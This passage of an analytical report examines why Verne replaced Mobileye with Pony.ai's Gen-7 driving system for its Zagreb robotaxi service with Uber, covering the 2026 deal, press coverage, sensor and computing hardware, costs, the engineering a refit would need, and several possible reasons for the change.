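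If this dating is right, Verne was testing a second driving system for at least two months while Mobileye still listed it as a partner. Mobileye may not have known, or it may have seen no conflict between a taxi service with Pony.ai and a future car with Mobileye Drive. Or it may just not have updated an old list.

### The deal of 26 March 2026

The joint press release, *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026), describes the terms in general language. Pony.ai would drive the cars, Verne would run the service, and Uber would offer it in its app. Verne would also coordinate the cars' use across its own app and Uber's.

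The car was the Arcfox Alpha T5 with Pony.ai's Gen-7 driving system. Pony.ai had developed the vehicle with BAIC and already used it in China. Verne received a car and a driving system that already worked together, whereas under the 2024 plan it had to fit an unfinished driving system into an unfinished car.

Tests on Zagreb's public roads were already under way, and the companies were preparing to charge fares. Juurikas (2026), in *Uber to invest in Verne*, noticed that the lettering on a test car still read "Project 3 Mobility", Verne's former name. The companies said only that the service would open "soon". Ride AI's *This European Supercar Maker Is Putting Robotaxis On Uber* expected paid rides in the second half of 2026, but they began on 8 April, 13 days after the deal was announced. The partners must have done most of the preparation before they announced it, which fits Pejković's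 remark about the start of the tests.

Uber's investment was less certain than some reports suggested. The three companies' joint press release states that Uber "intends to invest in Verne" and gives no amount. Verne's own announcement that day said more firmly that Uber "will also invest", as quoted by Badovinac (2026) in *Vern to launch Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb*, for the public broadcaster HRT. By 8 April, The Next Web's *Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service is live in Zagreb* (2026) described Uber as already investing.

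They also planned "a fleet of thousands of robotaxis over the next few years", in Zagreb and potentially elsewhere in Europe and beyond. The Zagreb service opened with 10 robotaxis. Even 2,000 with Verne would have more than doubled Pony.ai's existing fleet.

The plans for other cities were also at an early stage. The Next Web's March article reported that Verne had signed agreements with 11 cities. Two weeks later, Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) reported that the company had begun discussing permits with 11 cities and was considering more than 30 others. Both reports could be true, since a city can sign a general agreement long before it allows robotaxis.

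Verne also changed how it described itself. At the 2024 unveiling, it presented a purpose-built car as part of a complete service. In the March 2026 press release, it described itself as "building the operational layer for autonomous mobility" and said it had worked on operations, integration and regulation since 2019. This description would fit a company that runs robotaxis regardless of who makes them, and it leaves out the car Verne had spent years developing and the factory then under construction.

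The deal resembled other European partnerships with Chinese self-driving companies. In September 2025, Lider reported that Uber would test robotaxis in Munich with Momenta, and that Lyft planned to work with Baidu in Germany and the United Kingdom. The article mentioned Pony.ai only as an operator in China and did not link it to Verne. Roy (2026) later described the Zagreb deal in Euronews as part of a trend of Chinese self-driving companies expanding in Europe while they faced restrictions in the United States.

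### How the press covered Mobileye's absence

Croatian outlets covered the deal on the day it was announced, mostly in the companies' own words. Croatia Week's *Zagreb to launch Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service* (2026) and HrTurizam.hr's *The first robotaxi in Europe is launching from Zagreb* (2026) described the three companies' roles and quoted their chief executives. Neither mentioned Mobileye or addressed what had happened to the earlier plan.

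The Recursive, which covers start-ups in the region, was more critical that week but did not name Mobileye either. It wrote that the project had gone from a "homegrown miracle" to "a complex integration of global parts". It also dated Verne's announcement that it would buy in its driving technology to 2025, although Verne had announced the collaboration with Mobileye in February 2024. The article therefore leaves out the two years with Mobileye and reads as if Verne had given up a system of its own for Pony.ai's.

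Mobileye's absence drew more attention in specialist newsletters and trade sites. The Road to Autonomy pointed it out that week, and Ride AI wrote that it was "not clear what will happen to Verne’s own robotaxis built using Mobileye’s technology". That wording slightly overstates what was known, since nobody had said which prototypes contained Mobileye's technology. The surprise was understandable because, before the launch, Dispatches Europe was still saying that the Zagreb service would use Mobileye Drive.

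On 27 March, Juurikas wrote on the electric-vehicle news site EVwire that he had a "gut feeling" Verne was dropping Mobileye as the partner for its own robotaxi. He thought Verne might turn to the American chipmaker Nvidia instead, or to Pony.ai for the sensors, but said there was "no official info yet". He had also heard from an unnamed source that the two-seat car was still the end goal.

Twelve days later The Next Web stated as fact that Verne "originally planned to use Mobileye’s autonomous driving system before switching to Pony.ai". It gave no source, and its 26 March article had not mentioned Mobileye. Its reporters may have had information they did not cite. They could also have compared the 2024 announcements with the new deal. That comparison would be enough to support the sentence if it refers only to the Zagreb service.

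Neither Verne nor Mobileye appears to have commented publicly at the time on Mobileye's absence. Their silence could mean that the contract had been cancelled, that the project was delayed, or that the partnership was continuing but neither company wished to discuss it.

### Two meanings of "switch"

Juurikas and The Next Web were probably writing about different things. Juurikas was guessing who would supply the driving system for the two-seat car, while The Next Web's statement came in a passage about the taxi service that had just opened. People use the word "switch" for both, but the evidence of a switch is much better for the service than for the car.

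Pony.ai's technology drives the Zagreb fleet. Verne, Uber and Pony.ai all announced the arrangement, and when the service opened, *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026) described the rides as "Pony.ai-powered". Verne had planned to launch the service in 2026 with Mobileye Drive, but it opened that year with Pony.ai's Gen-7 system. It is therefore fair to say that Verne switched suppliers, though the terms on which Mobileye left are unknown.

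It is unclear whether Pony.ai has also replaced Mobileye in the two-seat car. The joint press release does not mention that car. Tech.eu reported in April that Verne would "eventually deploy" it, but did not say in that passage whose self-driving technology it would use. Even if Juurikas's guess is correct, it would not establish that Pony.ai is the replacement, because Nvidia was the first alternative he named.

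Verne might use Pony.ai's system in both cars, because it would then deal with one supplier and its staff would have to learn and maintain only one driving system. Pony.ai also describes its technology as "vehicle-agnostic", meaning that it can work in different kinds of vehicle. But Verne designed the two-seat car around Mobileye's equipment, and Mobileye still listed Verne among its vehicle partners in February 2026. None of this shows that Verne has made a decision.

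The Next Web described the Arcfox as a temporary arrangement until the two-seat car was ready for production. If so, Verne could have run its first service with Pony.ai and still kept Mobileye Drive for its own car. It could equally have been looking for a new supplier for that car, or using the Zagreb service to test whether Pony.ai should be that supplier.

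## Pony.ai's system and what replacing a driving system involves

Pony.ai describes its driving system as suitable for any vehicle, and by March 2026 Toyota, BAIC and GAC were building cars with Gen-7. Each model still needed its own engineering work because the system's parts depend on the car.

### Sensors and computer

Gen-7 has 34 sensors of six kinds. Pony.ai lists them in its annual report to American regulators, which it also published in Hong Kong as an *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026):

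- 14 cameras, which together cover every direction
- 9 lidars on the roof and sides
- 4 radars at the front, the back and the rear corners, with a range of up to 300 metres
- 4 microphones
- 2 water sensors
- 1 set of collision sensors

Pony.ai says its system can detect objects up to 650 metres away. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025) gives the same range for rain, snow and fog. This is hard to believe because the radars reach only 300 metres, so the longer range must come from the cameras or lidars, and fog impairs both. A city taxi seldom needs to detect objects that far away, since driving 650 metres at 50 km/h takes 47 seconds.

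The car calculates its position from satellite signals, motion sensors and a high-definition map. Pony.ai also designed a cleaning system for the sensors, because there is no driver to wipe mud off a lens.

Pony.ai designed the computer, which uses four Orin chips from the American company Nvidia. Together the chips can perform up to 1,016 trillion operations a second, according to *Pony.ai unveils Gen-7 Robotaxi at 2025 Hong Kong Auto Expo* (2025), a report by the Chinese car-industry news site Gasgoo. That figure doesn't measure how well the car drives. The computer is designed to last 10 years or 600,000 kilometres. In the Zagreb cars, it runs Nvidia's safety-certified operating system, according to Sia's *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb* (2026).

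### From sensing to steering

If a Gen-7 car approaches a junction as a cyclist comes up on its right, the perception software combines the data from the cameras, lidars and radars, identifies the cyclist and tracks her position and speed. The prediction software calculates several paths she might take and gives each a probability, say 80 per cent for riding straight on and 20 per cent for turning across the car's path. The planning software looks for the best response while allowing for the worst case, so the car might slow down early enough to stop if she turned. The control software then converts the plan into commands for the steering, brakes and motor.

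The cyclist may also change her mind because of what the car does. Pony.ai uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, to account for this.

Much of the software is neural networks trained on data, but Pony.ai's engineers added fixed, common-sense rules. For example, a pedestrian doesn't usually move faster than 10 metres per second, and a car doesn't usually cross a road barrier. The company also asked people to rate the system's driving for safety, comfort and efficiency. It used their ratings to train a scoring program, which then adjusted the driving decisions on far more examples than people could have rated.

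Pony.ai now trains parts of this chain together, an approach known as end-to-end learning, but keeps some stages separate. It claims that the system now loses less information between stages and that the cars depend less on maps.

Pony.ai's system differs most from Mobileye Drive in the perception stage. Pony.ai combines the data from all its sensors, while Mobileye keeps two separate channels. Combining the data can help when two sensors each detect the same object only faintly, but a mistake in the combined picture affects every later stage.

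### Training in simulation

Pony.ai trains its driving system in PonyWorld, a simulator it has used since 2020, because a system that learns only by copying human drivers has little chance of becoming better than they are. PonyWorld generates a traffic scene and the sensor data a car would record there. The driving software responds, the simulated road users react, and a set of measures scores the result. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The software can practise thousands of times with hazards such as an uncovered manhole or a child running into the road, without endangering anyone.

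Pony.ai estimates that PonyWorld can generate more than 10 billion miles of test driving a week, at least 100,000 times as much as its road tests once produced. The two figures are consistent, since the company's road tests covered several million kilometres a year at most. Five million kilometres a year is about 60,000 miles a week, and 10 billion miles is roughly 170,000 times that.

How closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic matters more than the number of miles. Pony.ai acknowledges that people may respond differently to a self-driving car than to a human driver. Drivers in Zagreb may also have different habits from those in Shenzhen, and the simulator can't reproduce those habits until somebody has recorded them. In April 2026, the month the Zagreb service opened, Pony.ai launched a version of the simulator that it says can find where the driving is weakest and direct engineers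 to collect the missing data.

### Backup systems and remote assistance

A Level 4 car can't count on a driver to take over when a part breaks. Pony.ai's chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, wants all such cars to be "fail-operational", which means that after a fault they can still drive well enough to pull over safely. Gen-7 cars have duplicate sensors, computing, power supplies and actuators, the devices that move the steering and brakes. They operate in one of three modes:

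- **Normal operation**, when everything works.
- **Degraded safe mode**, in which the car drives to a safe place after a fault.
- **Minimal risk condition**, in which the car at least stops in its lane without a collision after a critical fault.

The two emergency modes run on physically separate equipment. As Pony.ai describes them, they respond to faults the car can detect, such as a failed power supply. It is unclear what would trigger either mode if all the equipment works but the software does not recognise a pedestrian. Mobileye's two channels are meant to guard against this kind of mistake.

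The two suppliers offer similar protection against hardware faults. In Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz van, Mobileye divides its four chips between two computers. If one computer burns out, the other can pull the van over, a Mobileye representative said in Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*.

Pony.ai's remote assistants help in unusual situations, such as a temporary road closure. They can suggest another route or ask the car to pull over, but they can't steer or brake it. Pony.ai argues that this reduces the risk from hackers. It should also make a slow data connection less dangerous than if someone were steering remotely. One assistant looks after about 30 cars, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's 7th-Generation Robotaxi Achieves Profitability in Shenzhen* (2026).

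### The cost of the hardware

Pony.ai says the parts for Gen-7 cost 70 per cent less than those for the previous generation. The Robot Report, a robotics news site, lists reductions of 80 per cent for the computer and 68 per cent for the solid-state lidars. These figures exclude the cost of developing the software.

The cost in money is harder to find. In April 2025 Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, told reporters that its new robotaxis cost 20 to 30 per cent less than those of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, but gave no exact figure. TechNode's *China's Waymo rival Pony.ai slashes self-driving stack cost by 70%* (2025) put the production cost of a Waymo car at 100,000 to 200,000 dollars. On that basis, a Gen-7 car would have cost 70,000 to 160,000 dollars.

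A year later, the company forecast in *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026) that its complete 2027 robotaxi would cost less than 230,000 yuan (about 33,000 dollars) in China. That is less than half the lowest figure from the Waymo comparison, so the comparison is a poor guide to the current price.

Neither figure is the price Verne pays. The forecast is for cars sold in China, and Pony.ai plans a separate overseas version to suit local regulations and infrastructure.

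### How Gen-7 is built into the Arcfox

On 2 November 2024, Pony.ai and BAIC's electric-car division agreed to develop a robotaxi from the Arcfox Alpha T5, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai, BAIC BJEV to co-develop L4 Robotaxi based on ARCFOX αT5* (2024). They used a version of BAIC's existing electric-car platform with the backup systems that Level 4 needs. BAIC supplies a chassis with these backups, and workers fit Pony.ai's equipment on the production line, according to *Pony.ai Rolls Out Its 300th ARCFOX Alpha T5 Robotaxi* (2025).

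Fitting the equipment at the factory should make the cars more alike than converting finished cars one at a time. If the lidar brackets are in the same place on every car, the engineers can test one arrangement thoroughly and use the results for the whole fleet.

Mass production began in July 2025, eight months after the agreement. The companies moved this fast partly because BAIC already had the car and Pony.ai had been working on Gen-7 since 2023. Monika (2025), in *Pony.ai begins road testing of ARCFOX Alpha T5 Robotaxi in Shenzhen*, describes two years of engineering and manufacturing tests under a programme called Kunlun.

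By January 2026 the factory had produced more than 600 Arcfox robotaxis. They were already in commercial service in Beijing and Shenzhen, and the two companies planned to bring the model to Europe, according to *Pony.ai and BAIC BJEV Deepen Strategic Partnership to Accelerate Robotaxi Development* (2026). The Zagreb tests had probably started by then.

### Pony.ai's record in China

Pony.ai's fleet grew from 270 robotaxis at the end of 2024 to 1,446 on 25 March 2026, the day before the Zagreb deal. The 2026 figure is for vehicles produced, according to a footnote in the company's *Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter and Full Year* (2026), so some may not yet have been carrying passengers.

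Pony.ai ran paid services without safety operators in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, these commercial service areas covered more than 2,000 square kilometres in total. The Shenzhen service covered 21.7 square kilometres when it opened in March 2025 and 167.4 by December. Verne's service area in Zagreb was 90 square kilometres when it opened, and Pony.ai had already operated in an area that large.

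By the end of March 2026, Pony.ai's vehicles had driven themselves more than 65 million kilometres. That total includes trips with a safety operator on board, who can prevent crashes that the system would otherwise cause. By September, the total had passed 100 million kilometres, including more than 40 million without a safety operator, according to Sia.

Gabriella (2025), in *Pony.ai unveils seventh-generation Robotaxis at AUTO SHANGHAI 2025*, also reported Pony.ai's claim that its cars are ten times as safe as human drivers, along with a figure of 500,000 hours of driverless operation. If the claim refers to injury crashes, human drivers would have had about 10 in that time at Weast's average of one per 50,000 hours, and cars ten times as safe would have had one.

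One crash is too few to establish a rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of crashes would run from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the cars could be anywhere from less than twice to almost 400 times as safe as human drivers. Pony.ai may also have counted minor collisions, which would give a firmer result.

Gasgoo reported in March 2026 that commercial insurance for the cars cost about half as much as for traditional taxis. This is a good sign for their safety because insurers lose money if they underestimate risk, but premiums also depend on repair costs and how much an insurer wants the business.

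#### What breakeven means

Pony.ai says its robotaxis broke even in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026, meaning that the average car's revenue covered the cost of running it. *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen* (2026) lists the costs counted as depreciation of the car and driving equipment, charging, maintenance, remote operations, insurance, labour, parking and network infrastructure.

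In Shenzhen that February, each car earned an average of 338 yuan (about 48 dollars) a day from 23 orders, or just over 2 dollars an order. At such low fares, the price of the car matters. A robotaxi that costs 230,000 yuan and lasts ten years loses an average of 63 yuan in value each day, nearly a fifth of that revenue.

The calculation leaves out most of what Pony.ai spends. In 2025 the whole company had revenue of 90 million dollars, research and development costs of 217 million and an operating loss of 261 million. Robotaxi services brought in only 16.6 million. The breakeven claim can therefore be true while the company loses a lot of money, and it may not hold elsewhere. In Croatia, a day's wages for a safety operator in the car would probably exceed 48 dollars.

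### Gen-7 and Mobileye Drive compared

The number of sensors in Mobileye Drive depends on the vehicle. Mobileye's 2024 specification includes three lidars, but Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD has nine, according to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*.

| | Gen-7 | Mobileye Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 14 | 13 |
| Lidars | 9 | 3 in the 2024 specification, 9 in the ID. Buzz AD |
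| Radars | 4 | 5 in the ID. Buzz AD |
| Computer | 4 Nvidia Orin chips | 4 EyeQ6 High chips |
| Maps | High-definition maps | REM maps, which ordinary cars help to make |
| Driverless service by March 2026 | Paid service in parts of four Chinese cities | Expected to begin with MOIA during 2026 |

The hardware is similar, especially between Gen-7 and Volkswagen's version of Mobileye Drive. The last row shows a much larger difference. On its call about the 2025 results, Mobileye said its first major public milestone would be removing safety drivers from MOIA's robotaxis, which it expected to do in 2026. Pony.ai had been charging for driverless rides in Shenzhen since March 2025.

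Mobileye's case for safety without a safety operator still rested mainly on its design and tests, while Pony.ai could also cite a working service. Pony.ai's record does not prove that Gen-7 is the better design, because Mobileye's separate channels may turn out to be safer and experience in Chinese cities is only partly relevant to Zagreb.

### Fitting a new system to an existing car

Verne could in principle have kept its two-seat car and asked Pony.ai to replace Mobileye's equipment in it. Neither company has publicly described such a project, so the likely steps below are based on what the systems need. The measurements in the examples are illustrative.

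The engineers would first need places for the sensors. Compared with Mobileye's 2024 specification, Gen-7 has one more camera, six more lidars and a different set of radars. Each needs a rigid mount and a clear view, and the car's own body gets in the way. Suppose a lidar stands 20 centimetres above a roof that is 1.5 metres high, and 60 centimetres in from the edge. Its lowest line of sight past the roof falls 20 centimetres for every 60 it travels outwards, so it reaches the ground at a distance of:

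$$1.5\times\frac{0.6}{0.2}=4.5\text{ metres}$$

The lidar can't detect a kerb any closer to that side of the car, and a child one metre tall would be entirely out of its view within 1.5 metres of the roof's edge. Raising the lidar by another 20 centimetres halves these distances but spoils the car's shape. Gen-7 has lidars on the sides as well as the roof, which help cover such gaps. Verne's designers had made the sensors part of the car's appearance, so putting sensors in new positions could require new body panels and tools to make them.

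The system also needs electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. The Zagreb service opened with 14-hour days. Over that time, a new computer and sensors that used 500 watts more than the old ones would consume an extra 7 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an electric car roughly 40 kilometres. The cooling system would have to remove the extra heat even when the car was standing in the August sun, and the backup power supply would have to be large enough for the new equipment.

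#### Brakes, steering and calibration

The driving system controls the car through electronic messages. Pony.ai's engineers and Verne's would have to agree on the format of each message, how quickly the car must respond and what it should do if the messages stop. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second that braking is delayed. The planning software also needs an accurate description of how this car brakes and turns.

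Gen-7 also relies on duplicate steering and brakes. Verne's car must have needed its own backups, since a passenger could not take over, but Verne would have designed them to work with Mobileye's computer. Connecting them to a different computer could introduce new faults, for instance if both computers in a backup pair tried to brake at once.

Calibration comes next. The software has to know exactly where each sensor is and which way it points, because otherwise the cameras and lidars would put the same object in different places. If a camera's direction is wrong by half a degree, the error at 100 metres is:

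$$100\times\tan(0.5^\circ)\approx0.87\text{ metres}$$

A misaligned sensor could cause the system to place a cyclist in the wrong lane. Gen-7 has 27 cameras, lidars and radars in total, which must be aligned and stay aligned despite potholes and temperature changes.

Even perfect calibration might not be enough, because the neural networks were trained on data from sensors in certain positions on certain cars, and a lower camera on a steep, wedge-shaped nose would produce different images. Pony.ai would have to check whether the software still recognised everything and might have to retrain it. It would also need to repeat physical tests, which for its current cars cover shock, vibration, heat and water.

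#### Maps, the safety case and approval

Verne's existing map of Zagreb was probably of little use to Pony.ai, because it suited Mobileye's software and Gen-7 relies on its own high-definition maps.

Pony.ai says it has reduced the time it needs to enter a new city from six months to half a month. In Zagreb, testing seems to have lasted four or five months before the first paid ride. Half a month may be accurate for adapting the software, but it doesn't cover everything a new service needs.

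A new driving system also requires a new safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. It typically lists what could go wrong, explains how the design prevents or limits each danger and gives the test results. Some of Verne's existing evidence, such as crash tests of the body, would still apply if the new sensors did not alter the structure. Verne would need new evidence about driving, because the existing evidence concerns Mobileye's software. In May 2026 Mobileye announced that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified its approach to Level 4 safety, but another supplier could not rely on that certificate.

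The authorities would then have to consider the new combination of car and driving system. Croatia's committee tests each service with a particular model of car, so results from a Mobileye test car would hardly have been enough to assess a car with Gen-7.

### Why a finished car needs less work

BAIC and Pony.ai had already done most of this engineering on the Arcfox before it reached Zagreb. They had chosen the sensor positions, provided the power and cooling, connected the computer to the brakes and steering, and tested the result on Chinese roads. The factory was producing hundreds of cars with the same combination of vehicle and driving system.

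Verne and Pony.ai still had to adapt the system to Zagreb and test it there. The safety case also needed local evidence, because performance at a junction in Shenzhen doesn't show how the system will perform at one in Zagreb. Awan (2026) reported in *Zagreb set for Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* that Verne took the lead on European approvals under the March 2026 deal. These tasks would also have been necessary with the two-seat car, but only after the engineering was complete.

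The Arcfox's history gives a rough idea of the time saved. BAIC and Pony.ai took eight months to go from their agreement to mass production. At the same pace, if Verne and Pony.ai had begun fitting Gen-7 to the two-seat car in November 2025, the first production cars would have appeared in July 2026. Another four or five months of local tests would have delayed paid rides until November or December.

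Even that is optimistic, because BAIC had an existing car and a working factory, while Verne had prototypes and a factory still under construction. The engineers would probably also have needed a second type of test car, with ordinary controls for a safety operator.

A finished car gives Verne less freedom to change the parts. To replace Pony.ai in Zagreb, Verne would have to either buy a different car or fit another driving system to the Arcfox, which would involve most of the work described above.

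## Why Verne changed supplier

Verne, Mate Rimac, Marko Pejković and Mobileye do not appear to have publicly explained the change of supplier. When the new deal was announced, Pejković said Europe needed self-driving services that could move beyond testing, and Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, praised Pony.ai's "proven technology", Croatia Week reported. Neither man compared Pony.ai with Mobileye. Companies usually praise their partners in such announcements, and in Mobileye's, two years earlier, Pejković had said that Mobileye had "the right experience, the right technology, and the right team".

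The explanations therefore come from journalists and analysts, or from comparing the state of the two projects. Pony.ai's tests in Zagreb seem to have begun in November or early December 2025, so Verne had probably turned to the company by that autumn. Explanations based on later events may show why Verne stayed with Pony.ai or when it announced the deal, but not why it first approached the company.

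### Pony.ai's working service

In 2025 Pony.ai, unlike Mobileye, had a driving system that already carried paying passengers without a safety operator. By the end of June it had more than 380,000 registered users, and its cars averaged 15 orders a day, according to S&P Global's *Pony AI's vision for robo-taxis*. Verne could have seen these figures before the Zagreb tests began. Khosrowshahi's remark about proven technology suggests that Verne switched because of this record, which The Recursive wrote "anchors the credibility of the whole arrangement".

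However, Verne opened with a safety operator in every car, so it did not yet need a driverless system. It had been running Mobileye's test cars with safety operators since June 2024, and might have been able to carry paying passengers in similar cars. Pony.ai's record mattered more for removing the operators. Popa (2026) reported in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* that driverless passenger rides began in Zagreb that September, five months after the opening. Verne hoped to make this change soon after opening, so it had good reason to prefer a system that already worked without operators.

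Other companies also had such a system. Juurikas thought that without this deal, Verne would very likely have joined Lyft and the Chinese company Baidu and used Baidu's RT6 robotaxi. He suggested, without giving a source, that both sides might have been negotiating with Verne at the same time. If he is right, Verne was looking for a complete, working robotaxi and had more than one to choose from.

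Pony.ai also had its own reasons to want Verne. Juurikas noted that most of its other European partnerships seemed to depend on the carmaker Stellantis, so Verne offered Pony.ai a way to bring the Arcfox into Europe and would handle the approval process. The Zagreb service was also Pony.ai's first commercial service outside China, according to The Next Web. A supplier in that position might offer generous terms, but the terms of this deal are not public.

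In a 2024 interview carried by the trade site Battery Technology, Rimac predicted that the next generation of driving systems would be "less rule-based and more purely AI". He was explaining why he trusted Mobileye to succeed where others had not, so the remark is weak evidence that he already doubted its technology, even though Mobileye's RSS is a set of rules. Pony.ai's engineers use fixed rules too, so a preference for less rule-based systems would not clearly explain why Verne changed supplier.

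### The promise of a 2026 launch

Verne's promise to launch in Zagreb in 2026 gave it a reason to choose the technology it could put on the road soonest. The company had already missed its 2024 date, and the failed unveiling had made people doubt the new one. When the service opened, Pejković spoke about the date, not the supplier: "We said we would launch in Zagreb in 2026. Today, we did."

Verne's original plan left little room for delay. Mobileye expected to remove the safety drivers from MOIA's robotaxis during 2026, and Verne would then have had to prove the system again in its own two-seat car. Fitting Pony.ai's Gen-7 system to that car would also have been slow.

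The promise does not explain why Verne moved quite so fast. Verne had until 31 December to keep it, but opened on 8 April, almost nine months earlier. According to The Recursive, Verne had announced around December 2025 that the robotaxis would appear in spring. Pony.ai's cars were probably already driving in Zagreb when Verne made that announcement, so the spring date looks more like a result of choosing Pony.ai than a reason for it.

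Competition may explain the rest of the decision. The Next Web reported that Waymo was planning a driverless service in London for the last quarter of 2026, and the three partners put "Europe's First" in the headline of their announcement. They had an interest in opening before Waymo, but none of them has said that this affected the choice of supplier.

### The unfinished two-seat car

On the day of the deal, The Next Web reported that the two-seat car was still in prototype testing and not on public roads. The factory at Lučko had not opened. Even a finished car would have had no controls for a safety operator. Verne therefore had to use another car to open its service in spring 2026.

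Verne did not necessarily have to change driving systems. Volkswagen was fitting Mobileye Drive to its ID. Buzz van, and Automotive News Europe had reported in 2024 that the van and Verne's car would share the same Mobileye platform and both enter service in 2026. Other operators could also get the van. In December 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, and Holo, which operates self-driving vehicles, chose MOIA with Mobileye Drive for the next stage of their project, according to the news list on Mobileye's *Driverless MaaS* page.

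Verne could perhaps have kept Mobileye by opening with ID. Buzz vans and safety operators, but there is no public sign that it tried. One possible objection is that Verne would have depended on a competitor for its vehicles, because MOIA belongs to a large carmaker with its own robotaxi plans. Another is that the van had not been used in a driverless passenger service, while the Arcfox had. The unfinished two-seat car can therefore explain why Verne changed cars, but not, on its own, why it also changed driving systems. The most likely further reason is Pony.ai's lead over Mobileye.

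### Uber's money and passengers

On the day of the deal, Verne said Uber's investment would give "additional momentum to our growth", Badovinac reported. Verne had raised its first large round of private funding in February 2024, and Juurikas thought Uber's money might be either a condition for the next round or a partial replacement for it.

The total Verne had raised from private investors rose from more than 104 million euros in late 2025 to more than 140 million by September 2026, the figure in Glas Slavonije's *Verne* (2026). Some of the increase of about 36 million euros may have come from Uber, which has not disclosed how much it invested.

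Uber could also supply passengers. A new taxi app has few users, and an empty robotaxi still costs money to park, charge and insure. Juurikas pointed out that when Verne's two-seat cars arrived later, they could get passengers through Uber from their first day on the streets. The Next Web said that Uber's support would also make Verne more credible to the regulators whose approval it needed.

This explains why Verne wanted to work with Uber, but it could have done so without choosing Pony.ai. Uber has depended on outside driving systems since 2020, when it sold its self-driving unit to the American company Aurora, and it has similar arrangements with two other Chinese developers, Momenta and WeRide. No public evidence shows that Uber made its investment conditional on Pony.ai. Uber may have insisted on a system that was ready for use, in which case Pony.ai's working service was again the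 deciding factor.

### Mobileye's progress and its other customers

Verne may also have found itself behind larger customers at Mobileye, most obviously Volkswagen. Mobileye's news list on robotaxis has two announcements about Volkswagen from March 2024 and later items on the Oslo project. The last item about Verne dates from the unveiling in June 2024, and none of the headlines of the six later items, up to June 2026, mentions the company.

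A list of headlines is poor evidence of how Mobileye's engineers spent their time. Mobileye's annual report still named Verne as a partner in February 2026. Since Verne's car and the ID. Buzz were to share a platform, much of the work for Volkswagen should also have helped Verne. Mobileye's business depends on selling the same system to several customers, and neither Mobileye nor Verne has said that Verne had to wait behind other customers.

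Mobileye Drive's slow progress is better documented. Mobileye had said production would start in 2025. In February 2025 it presented a new series of computers for its products, built around a board with two EyeQ6 High chips. In June 2026 it described Mobileye Drive as a system "that is being integrated into partner programs", and MOIA was still testing its vans, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*. By then, passengers in Zagreb had been paying for rides in Pony.ai's cars for two months.

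According to ABI Research's *A Strategic Full-Circle for Mobileye*, Mobileye put more emphasis on SuperVision and Chauffeur, its products for private cars with a human driver, as interest in driverless cars declined in the first half of the decade. It continued to work on robotaxis, but more slowly and as a supplier to other companies. ABI Research warns that such partnerships "can only move as fast as the slowest link in the chain". In Zagreb the slowest link may have been Verne, whose car had no factory, while Volkswagen already had a van.

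The Next Web's *Mobileye puts self-driving tech in 230 million cars* blames Mobileye more directly, giving Verne's change of supplier as an example of how Mobileye's deals with customers "have had a habit of slipping". Mobileye did lose the Zagreb launch, but the example doesn't show that it missed a deadline with Verne, because the two companies had planned the launch for 2026 and Verne turned to Pony.ai before that date had passed.

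#### Mobileye's own robotaxi business

On 16 June 2026 Mobileye announced that it would operate robotaxis itself. It plans to start with about 100 vehicles in a large American city in 2027, without safety operators, and to expand to about 17,000 over the following five years (Mobileye, 2026). Its subsidiary Moovit, which makes a trip-planning app, will handle bookings and fleet management. ABI Research noted that the plan closely resembles one Mobileye set out in 2019.

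This puts Mobileye in competition with some of its customers, although it said it remained committed to supplying them and called the new business "a complementary path to market". A company like Verne, which also wants to own and run fleets in many cities, might well hesitate to buy its most important component from a rival.

However, the plan came 82 days after the Zagreb deal and at least six months after Pony.ai's tests there probably began, so it cannot by itself explain Verne's decision. Mobileye might have told its partners about the plan much earlier, but no evidence of that has emerged. Verne's decision could even have influenced Mobileye's plan. ABI Research argues that suppliers are building their own services because partners can hold them back, and losing a launch in Zagreb would have reminded Mobileye of that risk. ABI Research does not mention Verne, so this too is a guess.

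### The grant deadline

The Road to Autonomy suggests instead that the approaching end of the grant period forced the companies to announce their deal when they did. The newsletter relies partly on a report by the Croatian news site Dnevnik.hr about a request to extend the project. Juurikas had already asked whether the same date was the reason for the announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
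| 25 March | Dnevnik.hr reports that a major amendment to the grant contract is under way, with a proposed extension |
| 26 March | Verne, Pony.ai and Uber announce the Zagreb service |
| 31 March | The project's original deadline |
| 8 April | The service opens, and Glas Slavonije reports that Verne has won its extension |
| 31 August | The extended deadline |

The argument is that Verne had a financial reason to change supplier. It had received 89.7 million euros, which it might have to repay if the project failed, and about the same amount was still available. The grant documents called for self-driving technology and a mobility platform. On this account, Verne lacked working self-driving technology and had few users for its platform. Pony.ai could provide the technology and Uber the platform, which would let Verne show the authorities a real service in Zagreb.

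The sum at stake was certainly large enough to influence Verne, since it was close to everything the company had raised privately by late 2025. The dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Dnevnik.hr reported on 25 March that an amendment was already under way, so Verne must have asked for it earlier. The Recursive wrote that the request had come a few days before. The one-day gap is between a news report and a press release, and Pony.ai was also publishing its annual results that week, which gave it another reason for the timing.

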